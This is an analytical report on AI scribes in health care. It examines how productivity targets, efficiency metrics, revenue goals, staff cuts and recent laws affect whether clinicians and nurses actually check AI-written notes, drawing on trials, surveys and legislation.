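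Other evidence suggests that many employers have left targets unchanged. None of the five systems in the study by Rotenstein and colleagues required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe, and UCSF added no productivity requirements. Most of the organisations that PHTI consulted saw no increase in visits, and most of their leaders said increasing them was not a priority. They worried that even reporting on patient numbers could undo the reduction in burnout and discourage clinicians from using the scribe. In an MGMA poll of medical practice leaders in May 2026, 46% said AI had made their providers more productive, but Harrop notes that several others had seen documentation time fall without a rise in visits.

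These sources may understate the problem. Employers have little reason to publicise a higher visit target, and the health systems that agree to share data with researchers may be unusually careful about raising targets. Rotenstein and colleagues have reliable estimates for only about five months after adoption, and a hospital might wait longer before revising its schedules.

An average gain of half a visit a week could still affect checking, because the scribe saves little time. If visits last 15 minutes and eight scheduled hours contain 20 visits, a clinician with a scribe spends nearly eight minutes on documentation per visit. Half an extra visit then takes about 11 minutes a week, while the scribe saves her about 21 minutes over 27 visits. On these assumptions, the extra visits use up around half of the saved time, although the confidence interval for the number of visits puts the share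 between a fifth and nearly nine tenths.

The average could also hide large differences between clinicians. If one in ten added five visits a week and the others added none, the average would still be half a visit. That clinician would have far less time to check each draft than before, while the other nine could use the saved minutes to check more carefully.

Even voluntary visits can become an obligation if an employer bases its targets on what physicians usually produce. Economists call this a ratchet effect, because good results in one year raise the standard for the next. If the employer in the earlier example raised its bonus threshold of 4,800 wRVUs by 5.8%, in line with the gain at UCSF, the new threshold would be about 5,080. A physician whose output had stayed the same because she spent her saved time on checking would need about 214 more short visits a year to keep her bonus, or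 nearly one every working day. Medicare's efficiency adjustment follows similar reasoning.

Hospitals could find out whether this is happening from records they already have. Appointment templates show how many patients a clinic planned to see before and after it introduced a scribe, and contracts show whether the wRVU threshold changed. The number of visits alone doesn't show whether a physician chose to see another patient or her employer added that patient to her schedule.

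## Efficiency as the reason for buying AI and the measure of its success

An employer can discourage careful checking without changing anyone's pay or schedule. Suppose a salaried doctor sees the same 18 patients a day as she did before her hospital introduced an AI scribe. The hospital bought the software to save time and tracks how many minutes each doctor spends on notes. Her colleagues' averages fall from five minutes a note to four, but hers stays at five because she now compares parts of each draft with the transcript. In the hospital's figures, she looks the same as a doctor who hasn't learned to use the software, and a well-meaning manager might send her for more training.

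If the hospital had bought the AI scribe to make its notes more accurate, the manager would want to know how many errors each doctor caught. The colleagues who finished their notes in four minutes might then have to explain how they had checked them.

Slow editing of AI-written notes can look like an adoption problem. *AI scribes save 15,000 hours—and restore the human side of medicine* (Feldheim, 2025) describes the rollout of AI scribes at The Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors treat Kaiser Permanente's patients. Some doctors who rarely used the scribe felt that editing its notes took longer than typing their own. The article lists this among the barriers to use, and the group is considering better customisation and outreach to specialties with low use. Customisation may well help, but some of those doctors may have been slow because they were checking thoroughly, and a programme that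 aims to increase use could easily treat them as reluctant users.

### How careful review becomes friction

In their commentary *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) explain how the promise of saved time can weaken clinicians' review of AI output. They argue that AI scribes appeal to health organisations because of two assumptions: that software can cleanly take over documentation, and that clinicians will catch its errors. The table sets out each step of their argument and its basis.

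| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Software writes the draft, and the clinician's work moves from writing to reviewing and editing | Data, from evaluations that found omissions and from interviews about why clinicians edit |
| The promise of saved time creates an expectation, perhaps unspoken, that checking will be quick | Inference |
| Organisations treat the clinician's review as the safeguard against errors | Partly data: studies show that wrong AI output can mislead clinicians, but mostly in diagnosis and image reading |
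| Clinicians check less closely, and slow review comes to look like "unnecessary friction" | Inference |

Preston and colleagues hedge the inferred steps with "may" and "might", and cite no study of how managers or colleagues regard a slow reviewer. Their conclusion is plausible, and researchers could test it fairly cheaply. They could show managers the same doctor's editing times, telling half that the hospital bought the scribe for speed and half that it bought it for accuracy. If the argument is right, managers told about speed should more often conclude that the doctor needs help.

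The commentary also describes work that measuring a doctor's editing time would miss. A draft might list a scan as definitely planned when the doctor and patient only discussed it. A secretary who then finds no order for the scan has to work out what the doctor meant, without having heard the conversation. Preston and colleagues consider this kind of extra work plausible but have no measurements of it. If it is common, a hospital could record time saved for its doctors while other staff spend that time clarifying the notes.

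Telling clinicians to be careful probably won't stop them from relying too much on automation. Preston and colleagues cite research from several industries suggesting that neither training nor accountability is a workable remedy. They recommend that organisations treat review as safety-critical work and decide when it happens, how much time it gets and what clinicians can check the draft against. They also question whether software should write the whole note, since clinicians could keep writing the most important judgements themselves.

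### Public claims about time and money

The Permanente programme's best-known result is a saving of 15,791 hours. Feldheim reports that 7,260 physicians used the scribe in 2,576,627 patient encounters over 63 weeks. This works out to 22 seconds saved per encounter, enough time to read about 88 words of a transcript, and a little over two hours per physician for the whole period. The gains were uneven, with the top third of users accounting for 89% of all uses and saving more than twice as much time per note as the others.

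Other writers have overstated such savings. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, says the Permanente hours were saved in 10 weeks instead of 63, which would make the weekly saving more than six times as large. Shroff (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes*, reports a saving of 16 minutes on every visit, but Rotenstein and colleagues found that saving over eight scheduled hours. With 20 visits a day, Shroff's figure would come to five hours and 20 minutes. A manager who believed it would expect far more than any scribe has delivered, and might blame doctors who saved less than a minute a visit for using the scribe badly.

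Executives increasingly want a financial return as well. Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* quotes Mac Boyter of KLAS, a health technology research firm, who says executives tell him that their clinicians love the tools but that they "need to see the money." One chief medical information officer first described scribes as "magic" that brought joy back to medicine, but now wants "coding uplift", meaning higher payments because the notes support more or better-paid billing codes.

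A revenue goal could discourage some corrections even when the doctor's own pay is fixed. If a draft lists a problem that the doctor never dealt with, deleting it makes the note more accurate but may lower the bill. A hospital that judges its scribe by revenue would then count the correction as a loss. Insurers provide some counterpressure. According to Advisory Board, many now look for unusual numbers of high-level bills and pay for the visit at one level lower, an average difference of about $50.

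A hospital can also adopt AI for one purpose and add a financial one. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe a trial at UW Health in Wisconsin that they designed to measure clinicians' wellbeing. Their slides also list "Margin Improvement". The number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million, and UW Health took $2 million out of its budget because of the savings. Once a budget depends on such savings, paying for more review time reduces them.

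### Perceived and measured savings

Doctors often believe that an AI scribe saves them time even when the record system shows little change. Adler-Milstein, DeMasi and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes*, compared perceived and measured time savings at UCSF. Of the 252 physicians who answered a survey, 86.5% said the scribe reduced their documentation time, but the reductions they perceived were not significantly associated with those the system measured. Physicians whose measured time hadn't changed still had a 31.1% predicted chance of saying the scribe had reduced it significantly. For those who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, a very large amount, the chance was 42.5%.

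Average documentation time for the 310 physicians in the full sample fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, but the researchers had no comparison group for this change. In weeks when physicians used the scribe for an additional 10% of their visits, they spent about half a minute less on documentation per scheduled hour. The researchers call the savings modest.

The perceived savings may still reflect a real benefit. A doctor who no longer has to memorise details during a visit may feel less hurried, even if the note takes just as long. But a hospital can't learn from a survey of perceived savings whether its doctors have time for more patients. Adler-Milstein and colleagues warn that asking doctors to see more patients could cancel out the gains in wellbeing.

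The study's measure of documentation time includes reading as well as writing and editing, so a minute spent checking a draft reduces the scribe's measured time savings as much as a minute spent typing. The researchers expect better software and greater physician trust to save more time by reducing editing, but greater trust could simply mean that physicians check less.

They also suggest that hospitals could earn a financial return by targeting the scribe at physicians who spend the most time on notes, because those physicians saved the most time. This is sensible if slow typing or awkward templates explain their longer hours. But some may be slow because they are thorough, and a hospital that counted every minute saved as a success might encourage them to be less thorough.

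### What evaluations measure

Evaluations of AI scribes have mostly measured time and satisfaction. Ekstrom examined six peer-reviewed reports from health organisations that had introduced scribes. Five measured efficiency systematically, and five measured satisfaction. None systematically compared how faithfully AI and human notes recorded the patient's story, and none followed the effects on clinicians' reasoning over time. Ekstrom chose the reports as illustrations, not as a representative sample, and classified them alone.

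A much larger review in *The Lancet Digital Health* apparently found the same imbalance. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that it covered 52 studies published between 2023 and 2026, including four randomised trials. Clinicians were consistently satisfied, but researchers rarely audited accuracy and hardly ever tracked errors or graded their harm in routine care. When they did audit the notes, they found substantial error rates, and omissions were a recurring problem. A smaller review from the University of Edinburgh, reported by Medical Economics (2026), also found little evidence on risks. Only 13 of its 27 articles were empirical studies.

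Much of this imbalance may exist because accuracy takes more work to measure than time or satisfaction. A record system logs time automatically, and a satisfaction survey takes a few minutes to answer. An accuracy audit needs recordings and trained reviewers, who may disagree about what counts as an omission.

The choice of measures matters because skipping the check improves most of the usual ones.

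| Measure | Effect if clinicians skip the check | How it looks in an efficiency report |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on notes | Falls | Better |
| Work after hours | Falls | Better |
| Notes finished before the next patient | Rises | Better |
| Acceptance rate | Rises | Better |
| Errors left in signed notes | Rises | Absent, unless someone audits the notes |

Better drafts would also improve the first four measures, so good results on them don't show that anyone has stopped checking. A hospital can truthfully report that a high acceptance rate saves its doctors writing, even if they signed much of the text without reading it.

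Afshar and Baumann used finishing a note before the next patient comes in as an outcome in their trial. Finishing the note that soon could improve the doctor's review of it, because the doctor still remembers the visit. But a doctor who signs without reading also finishes before the next patient, so this measure should be reported with an error count.

### Randomised trials of scribes and burnout

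The best argument for buying AI scribes is that they seem to make clinicians less exhausted. In a two-month trial, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, 2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, the rival product Nabla or their usual way of writing notes.

| Change compared with usual care | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
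|---|---|---|
| Time per note | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Task load, on a scale of 0 to 400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, on a scale of 0 to 4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. DAX Copilot saved no significant amount of time, yet its users reported less exhaustion. A hospital that measured only time saved would have judged it a failure. The two products' exhaustion results are too close to rank them, but relief apparently doesn't depend on saving much time. Rebecca Mishuris, a senior author of the five-system study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the modest savings were unlikely to account fully for changes in burnout.

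Nabla's time saving was small in absolute terms. HealthDay's *Background AI scribe can help doctors during patient visits* reports a reduction of 41 seconds, presumably per note, compared with 18 seconds in the control group. Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits, so the saving may have been larger in those visits. The company announced the trial under the headline *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025).

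Physicians in the trial reported noticing clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX Copilot and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. There was one mild adverse event. As in the Davis study, physicians could report only the errors they noticed.

In the Wisconsin trial, 66 clinicians started using the scribe Abridge in three waves, with those still waiting as the comparison group. Afshar and Baumann report high work exhaustion in 56.1% of clinicians without the scribe and 35.4% with it. Professional fulfilment also rose, but not significantly, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* puts the saving at 30 minutes.

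Afshar and Baumann did look at the quality of the notes. In a sample of 7,966, the average score was 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, apparently out of five. The team's toolkit includes an AI model for scoring notes, which probably produced these figures. The averages are reassuring about the typical note, but a small number of notes could still contain dangerous errors. The averages also don't show how many errors clinicians caught before signing.

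Evidence from outside the trials is less certain. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but the study had no control group. The researchers also list as a benefit clinicians' greater agreement that they could add patients to the schedule if urgently needed. *Evidence on artificial intelligence-assisted clinical documentation and healthcare workers' emotional wellbeing* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies and found that results for burnout varied widely. When Gong and colleagues pooled burnout studies, the range of effects they would expect in a new setting included no benefit.

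Even so, relief from exhaustion is a better-supported reason to buy a scribe than extra capacity. In a post republished by OncoDaily, Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, put the time savings in the two trials at 7 to 22 minutes a day. He said some of these figures could be overestimates, and he doubted that scribes would pay for themselves by making room for more visits.

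### Whether less exhausted clinicians check better

If AI scribes leave clinicians less exhausted, they might read drafts more attentively. A doctor who isn't worn out by typing should be able to concentrate better at the end of a clinic, when she has to remember whether the patient mentioned an allergy. On this view, a hospital that buys a scribe to relieve its staff also improves the review of drafts.

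The supporting evidence is indirect. Ekstrom cites research in which clinicians with burnout reported more medical errors. But a serious error can itself contribute to burnout, and the finding concerns medical errors in general, not mistakes clinicians miss in AI drafts. Part of the relief could also come from clinicians checking the drafts less, in which case exhaustion scores would improve while the notes got worse.

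No published study appears to have tested whether clinicians catch more errors when a scribe makes them less exhausted. The Los Angeles trial recorded how often physicians noticed inaccuracies, and the Wisconsin team scored the notes, but neither result answers the question. According to Ekstrom, how automation bias works in clinical notes is an open empirical question.

A staggered rollout like Wisconsin's would be a good setting for a test. Before each wave, and again a few months later, clinicians could review simulated visits and drafts with planted errors and answer the exhaustion survey. Results from those still waiting for the scribe would show how much people improve just by repeating the exercise. If relief helps, the clinicians whose exhaustion fell most should also improve most at finding errors. They might instead feel less exhausted but find fewer errors, which would suggest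 that part of their relief came from checking less.

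## Too few staff to check, and posts removed because of AI

Even a rested clinician on a flat salary may have no time to check AI drafts if too few people are on the shift. On a ward already short of nurses, each nurse has more AI-written handovers to read. A hospital may also remove a post once AI does the drafting, and lose the checking that the person in that post used to do. A fully staffed hospital may still give the checking to someone who doesn't know enough to spot an error or isn't allowed to correct it.

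These problems need different remedies. An extra nurse would help on the short-staffed ward, but wouldn't help a secretary who suspects that a note is wrong but never heard the conversation. Before removing a post, a hospital needs to know what the person in it does besides drafting, which isn't always obvious from the job title.

### When transcriptionists corrected the draft

Long before AI scribes, hospitals used speech recognition software to draft notes from physicians' dictation. A professional transcriptionist corrected each draft before the physician read and signed it. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) counted the errors at each stage in 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated at two US health systems in 2016. To establish what each physician had said, the team played every recording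 repeatedly and made its own transcript.

| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

An error counted as clinically significant if it could change how a reader understood the note and so affect the patient's care, even indirectly. In one example, the software turned Rapamune, which prevents organ rejection, into verapamil, a heart and blood pressure drug.

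The transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then roughly halved what was left. In a passage on clinicians editing and approving drafts, O´Kane and colleagues cite the fall in the share of notes with such an error, from 63.6% to 7.8%, as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but the number of these notes fell by 121, and 106 of that reduction came before the physicians saw the text. A hospital that used the figure to justify relying on physicians alone would be counting improvements made mostly by transcriptionists it no longer employed.

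If the physicians had removed the same proportion of errors, half, from the software's text, about 240 would have remained instead of 21. They would probably have done better, because some of the errors were obvious. In one note, "neck veins are evaluated" had replaced an instruction to follow up in three to five days. But they would also have needed more time. The average dictation lasted five minutes and 46 seconds, so playback alone would take nearly two hours for 20 of them.

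Some physicians seem to have barely read what they signed. Transcriptionists marked any word they could not make out so that the physician could fill it in. Sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks, and in three the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues question whether physicians have enough time for even a superficial review. They warn that moving all the editing to clinicians could increase errors. They cite a study of breast imaging in which 23% of reports made with speech recognition contained a major error, compared with 4% of conventionally dictated reports.

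The marks were useful because they showed the physician where to look. AI scribes don't reliably leave a gap when the audio is unclear, and one recorded an inaudible answer as an aspirin allergy. A hospital that removes its transcriptionist therefore loses someone who would mark an inaudible answer as well as correct the words.

The 91% figure probably doesn't carry over to AI scribes. Speech recognition has improved since 2016, and a transcriptionist only had to match the text to what one person had dictated. An AI scribe summarises a conversation, so anyone reviewing its note also has to judge what the note should have included. The study may have somewhat undercounted errors, since each of its two annotators missed about a fifth of the errors the other found, although most of the missed errors were minor changes to ordinary words.

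### A human scribe between the AI and the clinician

Massachusetts General Hospital added a person at this stage. In its 2024 programme at 14 primary care practices, mentioned earlier, a remote human scribe finished the AI's draft. The clinician then reviewed it, according to Mass General Brigham's *Hybrid Ambient Documentation Decreases After-Hours Work, Note Delays for Physicians*. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) reports that 66 of the 181 eligible clinicians enrolled.

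| Change from before the programme | Day 10 | Day 50 |
|---|---|---|
| After-hours work | +32.1% | −41.7% |
| Odds of a note staying open for at least two business days | −66.5% | −66.0% |
| wRVUs | +1.5% (not significant) | +12.1% |

Late notes became less common almost at once, but clinicians' after-hours work rose by about a third in the early days. It then fell sharply, so a hospital that judged the programme after ten days might have cancelled it too soon to see the improvement.

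The results are limited because the clinicians volunteered, all worked for one academic health system, and had more patients on their lists than those who did not take part (an average of 691, compared with 544). They may have had more to gain from help with notes. The main outcomes also did not include errors, so the study doesn't show how many mistakes the human scribes caught, or whether clinicians read the notes less carefully because a scribe had already read them.

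The AI may not account for most of the benefit either. In *Virtual Scribes and Physician Time Spent on Electronic Health Records*, a study at two academic medical centres, remote human scribes were associated with less time on notes and less after-hours work per appointment. Mass General Brigham, the hospital's parent organisation, plans to compare the hybrid programme with AI alone. If the researchers also count errors in the signed notes, they could show whether the extra reviewer reduces them, and by how much.

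UW Health in Wisconsin, by contrast, made its savings by using far fewer remote human scribes. This is a documented case of AI replacing people who wrote notes, although the hospital's figures count the clinicians who used the service and don't show how many scribes lost their jobs. Because the scribes wrote the notes themselves, losing them didn't necessarily remove a separate check. But a human scribe who can't make out a dose can ask the clinician, whereas a clinician with an AI draft has to notice a wrong dose herself.

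### Replacing the second reader in breast screening

Hospitals can sometimes remove a human check without harming patients. The best evidence comes from breast screening, where European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. Several countries have too few experienced breast radiologists to sustain double reading, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), AI took over much of the second reader's work.

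In the study that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, roughly a tenth of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or above. Radiologists could see the risk score throughout, but they first read the image without the marks. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

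*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the results on missed cancers.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
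| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with AI and found more cancers, without a significant rise in false alarms. The researchers also compared interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and that are discovered before the next round or within two years. They had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more of these with AI. There were 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI procedure narrowly met the standard.

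The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the 12% difference as a reduction. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range of 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, calls the difference nonsignificant but supports AI-assisted reading.

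*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial that supports this conclusion, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist plus AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. AI alone also met the trial's standard. Removing a human check therefore does not necessarily make care less safe.

### What an unplanned cut would leave out

MASAI's rules directed the second reading to the women most likely to need it. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers were in mammograms that scored 10. Anyone who read alone needed more than two years' experience in breast imaging. If the software failed to process an image, the ordinary reading procedure applied.

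The researchers had also planned how to tell if the new procedure was failing. After enrolling 80,000 women, they checked its detection rate, which was 6.1 cancers per 1,000, above the minimum of three they considered safe. They then followed the women for two years to look for cancers that screening had missed.

A radiology department could buy the same software and then leave a retiring radiologist's post empty. If nobody changed the rota, the highest-risk mammograms might get only one reader, like all the others, and that reader might be new to the job. The department could still cite MASAI to support the decision, but its procedure would differ from the one in the trial. Without a comparison group or a plan to follow up patients, the department might take years to notice that it was missing more cancers.

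Even with a plan, safely removing a reviewer of clinical notes would be harder than removing one of the radiologists who read a mammogram. Hospitals would need a reliable score for which notes are likely to contain a serious error, and some way to discover later that a signed note had left out an allergy. In mammography, the remaining radiologist also has one main question to answer and can see the whole image, while a clinician reading a note may have only the draft and a fading memory of the visit.

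The MASAI researchers don't present their results as a case for cutting staff. Jessie Gommers, first author on the 2026 results, told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still has to read each mammogram. She suggested that radiologists could use the time saved for other clinical work. The trial tested one AI system in one country, and it measured workload by the number of readings, which doesn't show how many posts a department could do without.

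### Nurses on short-staffed wards

Staff shortages can reduce checking even when nobody removes a post because of AI. Suppose four nurses share 24 patients, and each has 30 minutes at the start of a shift to compare AI-written handover summaries with the charts. Each nurse checks six summaries and can spend five minutes on each. If one nurse is off sick, the other three must check eight summaries each, which leaves three minutes and 45 seconds per summary. They will probably have less than 30 minutes, because the missing nurse's patients also need medication and washing.

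Nurses in the Massachusetts Nurses Association's annual survey reported unsafe staffing levels and too little time with patients, according to the union (2026). Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Showdown* (2026) reports that the survey covered about 480 nurses, many of whom said they were unprepared for the AI tools spreading through their hospitals. Understaffing and lack of preparation could each make checking worse, but the survey answers don't show how often nurses miss errors in AI output.

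McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* says that US care organisations have turned to AI as a potential answer to persistent staff shortages and administrative work. McKinsey surveyed more than 500 nurses, and nearly 65% used more AI tools than a year earlier. It also found that the tools had so far left the basics of care largely unchanged, which suggests that hospitals shouldn't yet count on them to make up for missing nurses.

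*Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* reports a survey in which 53% of nurses who used AI trusted it for patient care, compared with 12% of those who didn't. In the same survey, 39% of nurses were unsure whether the AI tools at their workplace were safe. Users may trust AI more because they have seen it work well, or because they have grown used to it. If the reason is habit, they may also check its output less, as the clinicians in Timișoara who trusted AI more said they did.

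AI can also affect how many nurses a ward gets. Some hospitals use software to estimate acuity (how ill patients are and how much nursing they need). In an early 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses by the union National Nurses United, half said their employers used such algorithms, and 69% of those nurses said their own assessments differed from the computer's (Advisory Board, 2024). The union argues that AI undermines nurses' judgement and patient safety, and it called for a pause. The disagreement doesn't show whose assessment was right, and a union's survey may attract nurses who already have complaints.

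Advisory Board also notes that these scores depend on nurses charting in real time, which could make a shortage worse. A nurse with too many patients charts late, so the software works from an incomplete record and may rate her patients as needing less care than they do. Managers who use the score to plan the next shift may then send too few nurses. The nurse can see that the score is wrong, but this helps only if she has the authority to change it or someone with that authority listens to her.

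In a consensus report by nursing leaders, the American Nurses Association (2026), a professional body, warns that AI may make accountability unclear, that nurses may rely too much on its output, and that poorly introduced tools may add to their mental load. These are expert judgements and don't measure how common the problems are.

Interviews in Germany show why nurses may expect to do more checking. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 14 nurses and 11 physicians about AI that could carry out several steps of a task by itself, such as arranging a discharge. One nurse said, "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts." Another expected automatic documentation to give her more time for patients, but would still want to check its entries.

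The researchers call this supervision "second-order workload". Participants from both professions expected to remain responsible when the AI made a mistake, and nurses put more emphasis on having to notice the problem and act on it. These were mostly predictions about systems the participants did not yet use, and the interviewers had described such systems to them beforehand. Still, a hospital that removed a nursing post because of the time AI saved would need to know how much of the supervision the remaining nurses would have to take on.

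### More patients for each member of staff

An employer can have fewer staff per patient without dismissing anyone. HealthDay (2026) reports that Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, California, has to correct AI notes that miss a patient's emotional tone. He said that how manic patients speak matters more than what they say. A reviewer with only the transcript could not easily correct this, so Boyer has to do it himself.

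Boyer can mostly ignore the AI scribe for now. He worries that managers will book more patients, expecting the scribe to save time, and leave him with more notes to correct. A Kaiser spokesperson replied that the company doesn't require clinicians to use AI. Boyer can therefore keep writing his own notes, but managers could still change his schedule.

The same question arises for the health system that hopes AI and other measures will give its nurses more bedside time and let them take on more patients. Its nurses now spend 37% of their time at the bedside, so ten nurses on eight-hour shifts provide 29.6 hours of bedside care. If that share rose to the hoped-for 41%, nine nurses would provide 29.5 hours, so the ward could lose a nurse and patients would get almost the same bedside time.

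The nurses' remaining hours would fall from 50.4 to 42.5. Nurses have to fit charting, medication orders, calls to doctors and much of the checking of AI output into those hours. The plan therefore works only if AI and the other measures save about eight hours of this work per shift, after subtracting the time nurses spend checking the AI's output.

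## Legal duties to review, and legal limits on how much one person may review

A hospital that gives its nurses more patients and too little time to check AI output may not be breaking any law. Recent laws on AI in health care mostly require a qualified person to review the output, but they don't set how long a review should take or how many reviews one person may do in a day. US laboratory law, by contrast, limits how many slides of cells one person may examine in 24 hours.

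### Laws that call for a human review

In the US, much depends on the clinician's review because the federal government doesn't test AI scribes before hospitals use them. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at the hospital system MedStar Health, told KFF Health News, "There is currently no safeguard in place." HealthDay carried the KFF Health News report in May 2026.

Under California's AB 3030, a clinic that uses generative AI to write a message to a patient about their clinical information must say so and explain how to reach a human, according to an August 2026 summary of existing law by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). The law's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, exempts messages that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed". A clinic can therefore either tell the patient about the AI or have a provider review the message, so the law doesn't require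 review.

A clinic would break this law if it sent an AI-written message without the disclaimer and no clinician had read it. A clinician who reads 240 words a minute can read eight words in two seconds, so signing off a 100-word reply in two seconds wouldn't meet the exception. A regulator would probably need a log showing when the clinician opened the message to prove the breach.

A clinician can also qualify for the exception and still miss an error. In the simulated inbox described earlier, most physicians missed each serious error, and a real patient would have received those replies with no notice that AI had written them. An earlier version of the bill, described in the California Assembly's *AB 3030* analysis, kept the disclaimer on reviewed messages and let the clinic add that a provider had reviewed them. Patients would have known to question an odd answer. The final version gives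 clinics a stronger reason to have someone review each message, but it removes the warning even if the review was poor.

Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), which applies to health insurers, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved may deny or change a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised* adds that this person must have reviewed the patient's medical history and other records. An insurer would break the law if it let software issue such a denial, or if the clinician signed one without looking at the records.

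A two-second sign-off could hardly comply with the review rule in SB 1120, because nobody can review a medical history that quickly. But the rule applies only to decisions about medical necessity. Cigna said the process behind its 1.2-second denials merely matched billing codes, and another insurer could argue that a similar process falls outside the rule.

Texas puts the duty on the individual clinician. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, a practitioner may use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations only if she reviews all records created with AI, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. Because the condition applies to diagnostic use, it may not cover an AI scribe that only writes up the conversation, though a scribe that also suggests a diagnosis would be much harder to exclude.

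Signing an AI-created record without any review would be a breach. Whether two seconds counts as a review depends on the board's standards, because the law sets no minimum time. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in a Texas Legislature bill analysis, required clinicians to review records "to ensure that the data is accurate and properly managed". A two-second sign-off could not have served that purpose for a note of any length. A Texas Legislature amendment replaced that wording with the reference to the board's standards.

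Lawmakers can also require an action that leaves a record. As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1411*, a 2025 bill on insurers, would have required a specialist to "open and document" the review of a patient's records before a denial. An insurer's software can log whether someone opened a file. The log would show if a specialist had signed off on a file that nobody had opened, though not whether the specialist had read it carefully.

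The EU's AI Act places more responsibility on organisations. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively, and to enable those people to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the AI, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most of the obligations for high-risk AI, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The second group includes medical devices, according to the National Law Review. Software that reads scans will usually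 belong in that group, but a scribe that only drafts notes may not count as a medical device.

Article 26 requires a hospital to support the staff who review AI output, but it doesn't mention time, so regulators and courts will have to decide whether support includes it. If it does, and a hospital's schedule leaves a radiologist two seconds to approve each AI report, her sign-offs would be evidence that the hospital had broken the article.

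### Whether a responsible clinician is enough

Lawmakers have good reasons to leave the length of a review to the clinician, who usually knows the patient and which details matter. A two-line reply about a repeat prescription takes a few seconds to review and a plan for a patient with sepsis takes several minutes, so a fixed minimum would waste time on the first and might be too short for the second. For decades, doctors have also signed notes that other people typed. If one named person answers for each note, that person has a reason to take care, and nobody can blame the software.

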